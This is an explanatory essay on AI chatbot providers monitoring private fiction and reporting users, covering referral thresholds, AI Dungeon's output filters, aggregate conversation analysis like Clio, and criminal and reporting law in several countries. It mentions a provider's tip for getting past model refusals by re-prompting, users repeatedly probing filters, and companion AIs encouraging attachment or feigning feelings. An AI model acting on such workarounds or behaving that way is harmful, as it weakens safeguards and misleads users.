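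The public defender Stephen Hardwick worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes. Novelists do too, and the reply for both groups is that a reviewer can tell from the surrounding text why someone is describing a crime. This may do little to reassure lawyers, since the reviewer has to read confidential material to clear it. Other critics, including the AI developer Charles McGuinness, recalled technology companies' cooperation with US government surveillance and doubted that referrals would remain narrow.

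Some critics of the policy said OpenAI had adopted it under pressure. Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, called it an "entirely predictable" response to lawsuits and press campaigns. Techdirt (2025) likewise argued that making companies liable produces more surveillance, though it granted that a referral could sometimes help. The lawsuit Techdirt had in mind concerned a suicide, but OpenAI had decided not to refer suicidal users. Supporters of referral can agree that liability for every tragedy would encourage companies to watch everyone, and still want companies held responsible for ignoring a danger they had recognised.

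### Who should set the threshold

Supporters of reporting disagree about who should decide when a danger is serious enough to report. At present, companies mostly decide for themselves. This lets them adjust quickly, as OpenAI did when it loosened its criteria in 2026, but it also lets them keep the details private.

Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six US companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. No company disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral, and none said it tells users afterwards. Only OpenAI stated that people decide whether to refer and limited referrals to imminent risks to others. This reading assumes that OpenAI's safety notice overrides its much broader privacy policy, which OpenAI doesn't say. The researchers did the grading themselves and agreed unanimously on 41 of 48 judgments. They studied only published policies, so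 companies may be more careful in practice.

They propose that a company refer a user only for a serious risk to life or physical safety, and only after a person has reviewed the facts in the conversation. The danger should normally be imminent and the target identifiable. They would allow an exception for concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, if the reviewer finds a real intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. Companies would publish in advance which facts determine a referral, and hand over no more information than necessary. Under these rules, the novelist could write a scene in which her arsonist fills a shed with petrol without risking a referral, provided the reviewer recognised it as fiction.

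Other supporters want the law to set the reporting threshold. In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, a personal opinion piece on the site of the Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC, Giansante argues that no institution should choose its own reporting standard when public safety is at risk and mistakes have no consequences. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals have reporting duties when they believe a patient poses a serious threat. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called it unacceptable for companies to decide alone.

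Neither comparison is exact. A bank looks at payments that took place, while a provider may be looking at an event that someone made up. Health professionals have usually met the patient. A statute would have to define what counts as a warning sign in a conversation, and Giansante doesn't propose a definition. But the argument holds even if legislators are no better than OpenAI at recognising killers, as long as they set the standard publicly, where voters and courts can challenge it, and someone outside the company checks whether the company follows it.

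Canada's government has proposed something in between. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot services to be open about their reporting thresholds in crises, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. A new independent commission would audit the services. It could also issue guidance on when they should contact police, according to the legal blog GALA. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. It was unclear whether he meant this bill, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*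 (2026).

Geist's worry about the incentives that liability creates applies to this bill too. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article, points to the bill's unclear duties and to fines of up to 3% of global revenue. Amazon's useless reports to NCMEC show that a company that prefers false positives to missed cases can flood an authority with reports. A statute could reduce the incentive to over-report by defining the reporting threshold narrowly, requiring human review and penalising careless reports as well as missed ones.

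Legislators could also limit what happens to a user after a report. Cheon and colleagues propose that prosecutors should need separate approval from a judge before using a conversation to punish someone for the conversation itself. Police could still use the report to prevent an attack, and could use the text as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules. If a company misjudged a story, police could still visit the writer, but prosecutors could not charge her over the words alone without the judge's approval.

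## The case for limiting the model instead of watching the user

A provider can refuse to write a scene without monitoring the person who asked for it. People who favour this middle view think a company may block some text entirely, because its model would otherwise help create it. But they don't think the company should record a user's failed attempts to get forbidden scenes, have a person read them or close the user's account over them.

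The main attraction of limiting the model is that the company doesn't have to judge users or read their stories to find out why they wrote them. A filter that blocks sexual scenes about children blocks them for a survivor writing about her own childhood, for a novelist and for a man with a sexual interest in children. This is unfair to the survivor and the novelist, but they lose only the model's help with a passage.

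### How AI Dungeon's walls work

After the false flags and wrongful bans of 2021, Latitude adopted what it calls the "Walls Approach," which limits the AI rather than the player.

The player first chooses what the AI may write. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* lists three levels. Safe blocks sexual, hateful and violent content, Moderate reduces it, and Mature allows it for players who confirm that they are adults. A filter for sexual content involving minors applies even on Mature.

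When the player types a line, the model drafts several replies. The system sends the model's output to Hive, an outside company that scores content for safety, and compares the score with the player's chosen level. It drops any draft that fails and shows the player one that passes. Suppose a player on the Moderate setting has her explorer open a sarcophagus, and one of three drafts is too gory. She sees one of the other two and isn't told about the gory one. She gets a message only if every draft fails.

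AI Dungeon attaches no penalties to private play, so a player who triggers the filter ten times in an evening has the same standing the next morning as one who never did.

Drafting several replies per turn also makes false positives less disruptive, because the story is interrupted only if the filter stops every draft. If the filter wrongly stops one draft in 200, a 300-turn story has a 78% chance of being interrupted with one draft per turn, but only about a 0.004% chance with three, assuming the mistakes are independent. Real mistakes aren't independent, because three continuations of the same school scene will share many of the words that confuse the filter, so the true figure for three drafts is probably much higher. Latitude says players now rarely have trouble with its filters, but it gives no numbers.

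Some refusals come from the underlying model. Developers train some models to decline certain requests, so a story may suddenly contain a line like "I'm sorry, but I can't continue". Latitude advises players to try again or add an instruction telling the model it is a writing assistant. Players therefore still depend partly on how another company trained its model.

Latitude's *Community Guidelines* ban many subjects from published stories, including incest, bestiality and sexual violence, but the only limit on private stories concerns the sexual exploitation of children. For example, a player may write privately about a love affair between an adult brother and sister but may not publish the story.

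Latitude's penalties for published work mostly concern publishing. Latitude can change a story's age rating, block its publication or take away the author's ability to publish, and authors can petition against that restriction. Particularly serious or frequent violations may lead to a ban from the whole platform, which would presumably end private play too.

### Where players have to trust Latitude

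A person may still read a private story if the player asks for support, sends feedback, or disputes a decision by the filter for sexual content involving minors. Latitude admits that this filter isn't always accurate and gives players a button for reporting mistakes. Pressing it lets the player continue but also sends the story "anonymously" for review. Elsewhere, Latitude promises that humans never review cases in which AI Dungeon's AI reaches its limits. Both statements can be true if software does the review, or if the promise covers only cases that players don't dispute, but Latitude doesn't explain which it means.

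The difference matters to someone like CabbieCat, the abuse survivor who objected to the 2021 policy. To correct the filter, she might have to submit the passage she most wanted to keep private, and the passage could identify her even without her username.

Latitude's *What's the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* goes further and claims that even staff cannot see private stories. But Latitude holds the encryption keys, so this can only be a restriction on staff access, which the company could change. The same page describes a filter that checks private stories for anything that may break the Community Guidelines, which would be much broader than the filter described in the guidelines themselves. The page appears to be older than the guidelines, so it may be out of date.

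Players can find out whether hitting the filter gets them banned, but they can't check whether Latitude keeps a log of failed drafts. They also have only Latitude's word that Hive, a separate company, deletes their text immediately and doesn't look at it or train on it. Latitude says that OpenAI shared players' text without its knowledge in 2021, so it could be sincere about a supplier's conduct and still be wrong.

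The *Terms of Service & Privacy Policy FAQ* of DreamGen, another fiction service, says that people don't "routinely" read private stories and roleplay, and lists exceptions, such as when a user publishes the text. This is a weaker promise than "never" reading them, but it may be easier to keep.

### Learning from groups of conversations

A company that keeps no record of individual users still needs to know how people misuse its model and whether its filters work. It can find out by having software summarise many conversations and show staff only the patterns.

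*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for grouping and summarizing conversations. A Claude model first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. Another Claude model then reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and description. A last check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

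In a sample of a million conversations, one group consisted of people who asked Claude to run a tabletop roleplaying game. An analyst could learn how common such games were without reading anyone's game. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49, which even the maker of a small companion app could afford.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude generate 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write realistic harmful conversations. That is plausible, but harmful topics are the ones a safety team most needs to identify correctly.

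About 10% of the 5,000 real conversations in the privacy test contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share was about 1.5% after the first summaries, and the researchers found no such information in the final group descriptions. An AI model did the checking, so the result depends on how well it recognises private information. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, some with invented private details added.

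Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it has since allowed some outside scrutiny, described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), each used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions and received grouped results but never saw a conversation.

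Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed. They did link one group to a popular open source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The audit didn't examine how Anthropic uses the tool internally, so users have to trust the company about that.

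In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that a local copy of Clio could leak private details from artificial medical chats into its summaries. They argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker.

Google researchers have developed an alternative with a formal privacy guarantee, called *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It uses differential privacy, which adds randomness so that including or excluding any one record can only slightly change the probability of a given result. Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image tools to do (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026).

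The guarantee limits the tool's use for safety, because if one conversation can barely affect the results, nobody can learn from them that one person is planning a murder. Clio lacks the formal guarantee but has a similar limitation. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

The descriptions can also make users look worse than they are. Anthropic warns that its tool sometimes interprets conversations too negatively, partly because its instructions encourage clear descriptions of harm. For example, it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what is wrong with each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong with all of them. The tool could therefore make a group of crime writers sound like criminals.

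### When the same tool leads back to accounts

The privacy protections described so far apply to Clio's research version. For safety work, Anthropic uses another version without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that only a few authorised staff can view the results, which can be linked to individual accounts.

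This version found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt to engage Claude in sexually explicit roleplay, and authorised staff investigated and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues explain that staff acted because the accounts were coordinated, and that Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for a single violation of its rule against explicit content. The distinction is sensible, but identical prompts don't always indicate coordination, since roleplayers who don't know each other may copy a prompt from the same forum. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts that Clio groups together. This protects these users from the software's mistakes, but staff who check their accounts may have to read what they wrote.

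On the middle view, the research version is acceptable, but the safety version is a form of monitoring. The two are not entirely separate, because when outside researchers' results reveal misuse, Anthropic passes the grouped data to its Safeguards team. The data isn't linked to any account, but the team learns from it where to look. Users have to rely on Anthropic to keep its research and enforcement separate, because the same technology can serve both.

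### Scoring only the model's replies

A provider can also study its model's behaviour without scoring what users write. Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues propose this for psychological harm in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026). Such harms differ from person to person and rarely show in a single message, so the researchers look for AI behaviour that might contribute to them.

Four of the eight chosen behaviours are claims by the AI to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. The other four are encouraging attachment to itself, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising unconditional agreement, and helping a user violate someone else's privacy.

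The researchers needed examples but didn't want to collect them from users' chats, so they wrote a definition of each behaviour and had software generate 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios from it. Several AI models gave 47,062 usable replies. Another model judged each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority decided the label. A human annotator who checked 2,959 of the labels agreed with 92.4% of them.

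The best detector had two stages. A lightweight classifier checked every reply and sent suspicious ones to a large language model for a second judgement. On human-labelled replies held out of training, the detector's precision averaged 0.86, and it found an average of 76% of the examples of each behaviour. These behaviours were far more common in the test than they would be in ordinary conversations, so precision in real use would probably be lower.

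The researchers then tested their detection method on outside data, including 7,637 replies from Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. They checked a sample of the detections by hand and estimated a precision of about 76% across six of the behaviours, though with wide uncertainty.

Roleplay caused a particular problem. When the language model judged the Replika replies without the first-stage classifier, it flagged 26.7% of them for claiming a physical body. Most of these contained actions between asterisks, which roleplayers use as stage directions. A companion might "take the user's hand" this way without anyone believing it has a body. The researchers had deliberately excluded creative writing and roleplay from the training examples they generated, so their results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a fiction app.

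Akpinar and colleagues recommend testing such a detector on synthetic and outside data so that staff don't routinely have to read users' chats. They also warn against using detections to judge individual users. These are proposals, and the paper doesn't report using the detector to monitor Microsoft's own customers.

The method collects less than a full scan, but a reply can still reveal what the user wrote. If a man tells his AI girlfriend that he dreads an interview, her reply will probably mention it. In interactive fiction, the model's replies may make up most of the story. Tracking behaviour over time also requires some record of which replies belong together. The researchers found that a reply encouraging attachment was about seven times more likely than usual if the previous reply had also encouraged it. A provider could avoid building user profiles by storing totals for each model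 version and deleting the underlying conversations.

### How to find a filter's mistakes

A company that doesn't read samples of private stories will find it harder to improve its filter, because test data reveal only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. For example, Latitude's developers might not have thought to test their filter on the phrase "8-year-old laptop" in 2021.

Supporters of limiting the model can answer that players will report false positives if reporting is easy and doesn't put their accounts at risk. This argument is more convincing for harmless passages than for embarrassing ones. Player reports also don't help with prohibited scenes that the filter misses, because a player who wanted such a scene has no reason to report it.

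Aggregate analysis can find some of a safety classifier's false alarms and some of the harmful content it misses. Tamkin and colleagues compared the decisions of Anthropic's safety classifiers with Claude's ratings. They found that the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful, and missed 40% of the conversations in a group of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content. But they treated Claude's ratings as correct, so they would not have noticed any mistake that Claude and the classifiers shared.

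People still had to read some real conversations to establish that Clio worked. Staff compared 200 conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In the 2026 pilot nobody could read the conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that this made badly worded questions hard to detect. The researchers practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. A provider could instead ask volunteers for samples, as Latitude does when it collects data for its models. Volunteers would have agreed to let someone read their stories, though they might not write the same kinds of stories as other users.

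### Repeat attempts

A provider that records nothing can't recognise a user who keeps trying to get prohibited content. Having the model draft several replies to each request makes this problem worse, because each draft is another chance for the filter to miss something. Suppose a filter misses 5% of prohibited drafts, and each of a user's requests produces three of them. If the misses are independent, at least one draft gets through about 14% of the time. After 20 attempts, the user has about a 95% chance of having succeeded. A provider that counted the attempts could have stopped the user long before then.

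Supporters can reply that the company should fix the filter, or make it stricter when several drafts fail at once. It could also slow down repeated attempts within a session and erase the count when the session ends. Counting attempts would be a mild form of monitoring, but it would leave no file on the user. If the user never gets past the filter, the company has achieved its purpose without knowing who he is.

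This reply works for stopping the model from writing the scene, but not for finding people who may abuse a real child. Someone who gives up on AI Dungeon after 50 attempts might be a danger to children or might only have wanted a story, and Latitude will have nothing to give the police in either case. Supporters of reporting consider this a serious loss. How serious it is depends on how often such attempts indicate real danger.

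### Emergencies

The hardest drawback to accept is that nobody will notice a real emergency. If the man who tells his AI companion every night how much he hates his brother wrote one evening that he had bought a gun, no employee would learn of it under a design like AI Dungeon's. Neither Clio's research version nor a count of the model's replies would identify him.

The model could still stop the roleplay, ask whether the man means it, refuse to help and give him a crisis line number, all without telling anyone. This might help a man who is frightened by his own thoughts, but it would not protect the brother if the man has already made up his mind.

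Defenders of the design can argue that reading users' stories puts people at risk too. The contractor who leaked AI Dungeon stories in 2021 had access to them only because OpenAI was trying to detect sexual content about children. The man might also never have mentioned the gun if he had thought someone was reading, and then monitoring would have missed it too. This second argument is weaker now that many ChatGPT users have had the chance to learn about police referrals and some apparently still describe violent plans to it.

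The argument for accepting the risk is stronger for a game than for a general assistant. AI Dungeon players expect murders in the game, so a threat there is usually part of the plot. People use ChatGPT to work on novels, but also to discuss family quarrels and ask about guns, so a company that never looked at these conversations would miss more real threats. A general assistant could offer a separate fiction mode with the same protections as AI Dungeon, but someone planning an attack could choose that mode too.

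## What the law forbids in a private story and requires of providers

A novelist who invents a murder in a private chat generally commits no crime in the United States, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom or the European Union. Violent writing usually becomes criminal only as part of another act, such as sending a threat to its target or conspiring with another person. Prosecutors alleged such a conspiracy in the Valle case, which concerned a New York police officer's online fantasies. Sexual writing about children is the main exception. Canada and Australia can punish it even without pictures, and American prosecutors have won convictions over text by proving it was obscene.

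Providers' legal duties are mostly narrower than their own policies. American law, for instance, requires a company to report certain crimes against children once it knows of them, but doesn't require it to look for them.

### Private possession in the United States

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the text of a recent appeal ruling, quotes the Court's conclusion that the government may not dictate what someone "sitting alone in his own house" reads or watches. States can still ban the sale and distribution of obscene films.

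Much explicit writing is not legally obscene. A work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Sexual photographs of real children fall under a stricter rule. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court let states ban possession of them even at home, because buyers create a market for the abuse and each picture is a lasting record of it. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the court refused to extend this reasoning to invented children and struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show a minor, which had applied whether or not the images were obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, including drawings and computer-generated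 pictures, even if the minor does not exist.

These precedents left it unclear whether someone could keep an obscene picture of an invented child at home. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026), writing for the federal appeals court covering Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that they could. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer, installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, made hundreds of sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. On 25 August 2026 the court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, but the charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor remain.

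The government argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, keep up demand for real abuse images and make it harder to prove that a picture shows a real child. According to the opinion, the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. The judges had misgivings about applying a precedent that predates modern image generators, and two of them asked the Supreme Court for guidance.

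The ruling is about pictures, but its reasoning should protect a written story at least as well. The government's most serious new concern, which is about proof, doesn't apply to prose because investigators won't mistake text for a photograph of a missing child.

### When words alone are obscene

The federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material, so it excludes written stories. Prosecutors have used obscenity laws against such stories instead. One of these laws, 18 U.S.C. § 1462, makes it a crime to knowingly use an "interactive computer service" to carry obscene writing across state lines, or to knowingly receive it from such a service.

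Dwight Whorley had a previous conviction for downloading child pornography when staff at a Virginia job centre caught him printing sexual cartoons of children. Prosecutors also charged him for 20 text-only emails describing incest and molestation by doctors. He argued on appeal that words alone can't be obscene. In *US v. Dwight Whorley* (Niemeyer, Jones and Gregory, 2008), the majority rejected this argument because the Supreme Court had upheld an obscenity conviction over a book without pictures in 1973. Whorley's 20-year sentence also reflected the cartoons, photographs of real children and his record. Gregory dissented on the emails and, Stanford CIS (2009) reports, wondered whether Vladimir Nabokov could have been convicted for emailing excerpts from *Lolita*.

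Thomas Arthur ran a website called Mr. Double from his home in Texas. It held more than 25,000 erotic stories by several thousand authors, and many described the rape, torture and murder of children. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* lists five counts for trafficking in text stories, along with others for drawings and for running the business. Judge Higginson (2022), in *United States of America versus Thomas Alan Arthur*, upheld every count except one, for a simple drawing of an adolescent that the court did not find patently offensive. The district court again sentenced him to 40 years, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the sentence in *United States v. Arthur* (2024).

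Arthur had compared his site's stories to *Lolita* and *The Color Purple*. The judges replied that the stories depicted violent sexual acts and almost nothing else. This distinction should protect a serious novel about abuse, but it is harder to apply to a private session because the test considers the work as a whole, and a classifier may flag one scene from a draft whose other chapters haven't been written. The judges also had little help from the trial, where the defence called no witnesses.

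At the hearing, the government said that everyone who had used Arthur's website could face felony charges for possessing obscene material. The court noted that this could mean thousands or even millions of people. The government's position is hard to reconcile with *Stanley* for anyone who only kept a story at home, though the obscenity laws do apply to people who send or receive one.

### Whether a story on a company's server is still private

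A writer who uses ChatGPT sends her text to OpenAI's computers and receives new text from them. If a passage is obscene, a prosecutor could argue that she used an interactive computer service to send or receive it, even if she never shows it to anyone.

The Whorley ruling supports this argument. The majority held that *Stanley* protects possession in the home but doesn't create a right to receive obscene material through a computer service. The court didn't require the material to be for sale, and the people exchanging the emails were consenting adults.

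In *US v. Dwight Whorley* (Niemeyer and Gregory, 2009), the full court voted ten to one against reconsidering Whorley's case, with Gregory dissenting. Niemeyer wrote that the government may regulate obscenity in any form, and that sexual fantasies didn't excuse Whorley. Gregory considered the convictions punishment for private thoughts about imaginary children. He argued that an email inbox had become as much a store of a person's "thoughts and dreams" as the home. His argument is stronger for a session with a model, because no other person takes part in the conversation.

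The Anderegg ruling gives the writer only limited help. The judges were deciding a charge that rested only on keeping images at home, and Anderegg ran the model on his own machine. The government pointed out that his laptop had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too, but they accepted that the government can regulate obscene material in transit. Someone who writes the same scene with a model on her own computer therefore has a stronger claim to *Stanley*'s protection than someone who uses a company's server.

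None of these rulings decides whether a user receives obscenity when a chatbot writes it for that user alone. A court that followed Whorley closely could hold that the user does. A court could also treat the server as a writing tool, since the text passes only between the user and the server.

### Canada's exception for works of the imagination

Canada's Criminal Code definition of "child sexual abuse and exploitation material", called child pornography until October 2025, includes some purely written material. It covers writing that advocates sexual crimes against children, and writing whose dominant characteristic is the description of such crimes for a sexual purpose.

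*R v Sharpe* (2001) concerned a man who possessed sexual stories about children as well as photographs. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possessing such material but made an exception for written or visual works that a person creates alone and keeps to themselves, solely for personal use. The court was concerned that the ban would otherwise cover diaries and private drawings, bringing the state close to policing thought. The exception also covers making such a work, but ends if the author shares it. At Sharpe's retrial, the judge acquitted him over the stories and convicted him over the photographs.

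In 2005, Canada's Parliament widened the definition of written child pornography and replaced the defence of artistic merit with one that requires a legitimate purpose, such as art, and no undue risk of harm to children. In 2020, a Quebec judge acquitted the novelist Yvan Godbout, whose published horror version of *Hansel and Gretel* included a father's abuse of his daughter, and found parts of the definition unconstitutional.

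A story written with a model fits the exception in *Sharpe* awkwardly. The author may not have created it "alone" if the model wrote half the sentences, though a court could decide that software isn't a second person. The author also doesn't hold it alone if the provider keeps a copy that its staff can open. Running the model at home would remove the problem of the provider's copy, but not the question of who created the story. The exception was meant for writing like a private diary, and it would be odd if a writer lost it because a company stored her draft without reading it.

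### The Australian novelist

Lauren Mastrosa, a marketing executive for a Christian charity, wrote an erotic novel called *Daddy's Little Toy* under a pen name. Its main character, Lucy, is 18 and roleplays as a toddler with her father's best friend. 1News' *Sydney ex-charity staffer spared jail over child abuse fiction* (2026) reports that a few advance readers had received the book in March 2025. Police arrested Mastrosa after a complaint, before the book was published more widely.

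A court in Sydney convicted Mastrosa of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material. In April 2026 it gave her an 18-month community corrections order, and the conviction put her on the Child Protection Register for eight years. Bolza's *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* reports that Mastrosa's lawyer said she had made a mistake while trying to write an erotic book. Prosecutors argued that the book made child abuse material seem normal and fuelled a market for exploitation. Mastrosa appealed against the conviction and the sentence, and a hearing was due in June.

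Lucy's stated age didn't make the book legal, because the law in New South Wales covers descriptions of a person who "appears to be" or "is implied to be" a child. To be illegal, the material must also offend reasonable people, and a court has to consider any literary merit. The definition could cover adult roleplay on a companion app in which both characters are adults but one acts like a child.

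Mastrosa had given her book to readers, so her case doesn't show that police would pursue a draft nobody else had seen. But producing and possessing the material are separate offences from distributing it, and the state has no exception like the one in *Sharpe*. An Australian who asks a model for such a story runs a legal risk even if she deletes it without showing anyone.

### Britain and the European Union

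In England and Wales, the main offences of possessing child abuse material concern images, and possessing a written story is generally lawful. The exception is a 2015 law against "paedophile manuals", which bans possessing material in any form that contains advice or guidance on sexually abusing children. A detailed scene could fall under that law if it worked as instructions.

Publishing an obscene text is a crime in England and Wales, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal held that sending one to a single person in an internet chat can count as publication. The test for obscenity is whether the text would tend to deprave and corrupt the people likely to read it, and in a private session no person is likely to read it. It would be strange for a prosecutor to treat the company's reviewers as the readers, since their job is to look for such text.

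EU law requires member states to criminalise child abuse images, including realistic images of children who don't exist. Its minimum definition covers visual material, so each member state sets its own law on written material. Germany bans distributing sexual writing about children, but bans possession only of material showing real or realistic events. A company serving all of Europe therefore can't rely on the EU definition alone to set one rule for private stories.

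### What American providers must report

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, the main US reporting law, a provider that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence involving child pornography must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. In 2024, Congress added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors to the offences that providers must report. A provider may also report a planned or imminent offence but doesn't have to.

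Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* sets out the fines for knowingly failing to report. A service with at least 100 million monthly users faces up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for each later one. Smaller services face up to $600,000 for a first failure and $850,000 for each later one. A provider that makes a report must preserve its contents for a year, so a mistaken report can keep a private conversation on file even if the user wants to delete it.

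A purely written story about an invented child isn't child pornography under federal law, and § 2258A doesn't list the obscenity offences of which Whorley and Arthur were convicted. A company therefore has no federal duty to report the story, even if a jury might find it obscene. A request for a sexual picture of a child is different, because it could be an attempt to make illegal material. NCMEC receives reports of such requests as well as finished images. NCMEC's *Briefly* attributes part of the rise in AI-related reports, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, to companies starting to report text prompts and uploads.

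OpenAI probably goes further than the law requires when it reports a person who only asked for a story. It also passes some of the enforcement to developers who build on its models. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), when a user of a developer's app tries to generate prohibited material, OpenAI tells the developer and expects it to ban the user. It cuts off developers who don't fix a persistent problem. A small roleplay service may therefore have to ban someone because its supplier insists, as Latitude's experience in 2021 might suggest.

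### Why Congress doesn't order companies to search

Section 2258A expressly does not require providers to monitor users or to "search, screen, or scan" for violations. This protects users' privacy. It also protects prosecutions, because a court could treat scanning required by law as a government search and exclude the evidence if there was no warrant.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read private communications, but not searches by a company acting on its own. Dropbox's search of a man's files led to his conviction, and in May 2026 a federal appeals court rejected his objection to the search. ISBA's *U.S. v. Blocker* (2026) explains that the court held that private searches fall outside the amendment and that he had accepted terms allowing the company to check stored data. Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child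 Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026) notes that appeals courts disagree about whether accepting such terms counts as consent.

A company that searches because the government requires it to can become an agent of the state. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches. It included tests that federal rules allowed but didn't require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. If Congress ordered chatbot companies to scan every private story for signs of abuse, a defendant could argue that each scan was a search without a warrant. A court that agreed might exclude the evidence, which could let some offenders go free.

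The same rules limit what police may do after a flag. They may generally look without a warrant at what a company's employee has already examined, but no further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched email attachments to known abuse images, and no employee had opened those copies. The appeals court in California held that a government agent needed a warrant to open them. Another appeals court had allowed a similar search the year before, reasoning that a file match is almost certain to be right.

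A classifier's score for a story offers no such certainty. If software sent police a flagged chapter that no one had read, the reasoning in *Wilson* suggests that they would need a warrant to open it. If a reviewer had read the chapter first, police probably wouldn't need one. Human review can clear an innocent novelist before police hear of her, but if the reviewer mistakenly reports her, police can probably read the chapter without a warrant.

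### Emergencies and requests from police

No general federal law requires an American chatbot company to tell police that a user may commit murder. The Stored Communications Act limits what online services may disclose, but it allows a service to give police the content of communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. Courts have not settled how far the act covers chatbots, but companies have built their policies around this exception.

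OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires US authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to get a user's conversations, though a subpoena may be enough for information such as account details. If they claim an emergency, they must explain the danger, why there isn't time for a warrant and how the data would help prevent harm. OpenAI then decides case by case. People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have their accounts with an Irish company, which requires an Irish judge's order except in emergencies or some cases involving foreign authorities.

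Under the policy, OpenAI promises to notify a user before handing over data that a government has demanded, unless the law forbids it or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. The promise covers only government demands, so it does not apply when OpenAI contacts police about a user on its own initiative. The novelist would therefore be more likely to hear about a detective's warrant than about a referral by OpenAI, although the referral is more likely to rest on a misunderstanding of her story.

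### Reporting duties elsewhere

Canada's mandatory reporting law requires internet services to notify police if they have reasonable grounds to believe someone has used their service to commit a child abuse material offence. It doesn't require them to search for such offences. Because the Canadian offences cover some writing, a story could trigger the duty to report even though it wouldn't trigger § 2258A. However, the law was written for internet access, content hosting and email, and it is uncertain whether it applies to a chatbot's stored conversations.

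Canada has no equivalent duty for violence. Giansante wrote in May 2026 that no clear legal framework required AI companies to alert authorities to dangerous behaviour. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact and discussed with the government a protocol for Canadian experts to assess flagged conversations. Outside experts might judge better than a company's staff, but if the government appointed them, a user could argue that the state was searching private chats. Bill C-34 would require companies to be open about their reporting thresholds.

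Australian federal law requires internet service providers and content hosts to refer child abuse material to the federal police once they know their service gives access to it. The definition of this material includes text, as it does in Canada.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 contains a duty to report child sexual exploitation to the National Crime Agency, but the duty applies to services on which users encounter each other's content, so a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced plans to bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content.

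The EU comes closest to creating a legal duty to report threats of violence. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. It is not clear whether a chatbot company counts as a host for its users' saved conversations. If it does, it would have to report a real murder plan it came across but wouldn't have to look for one.

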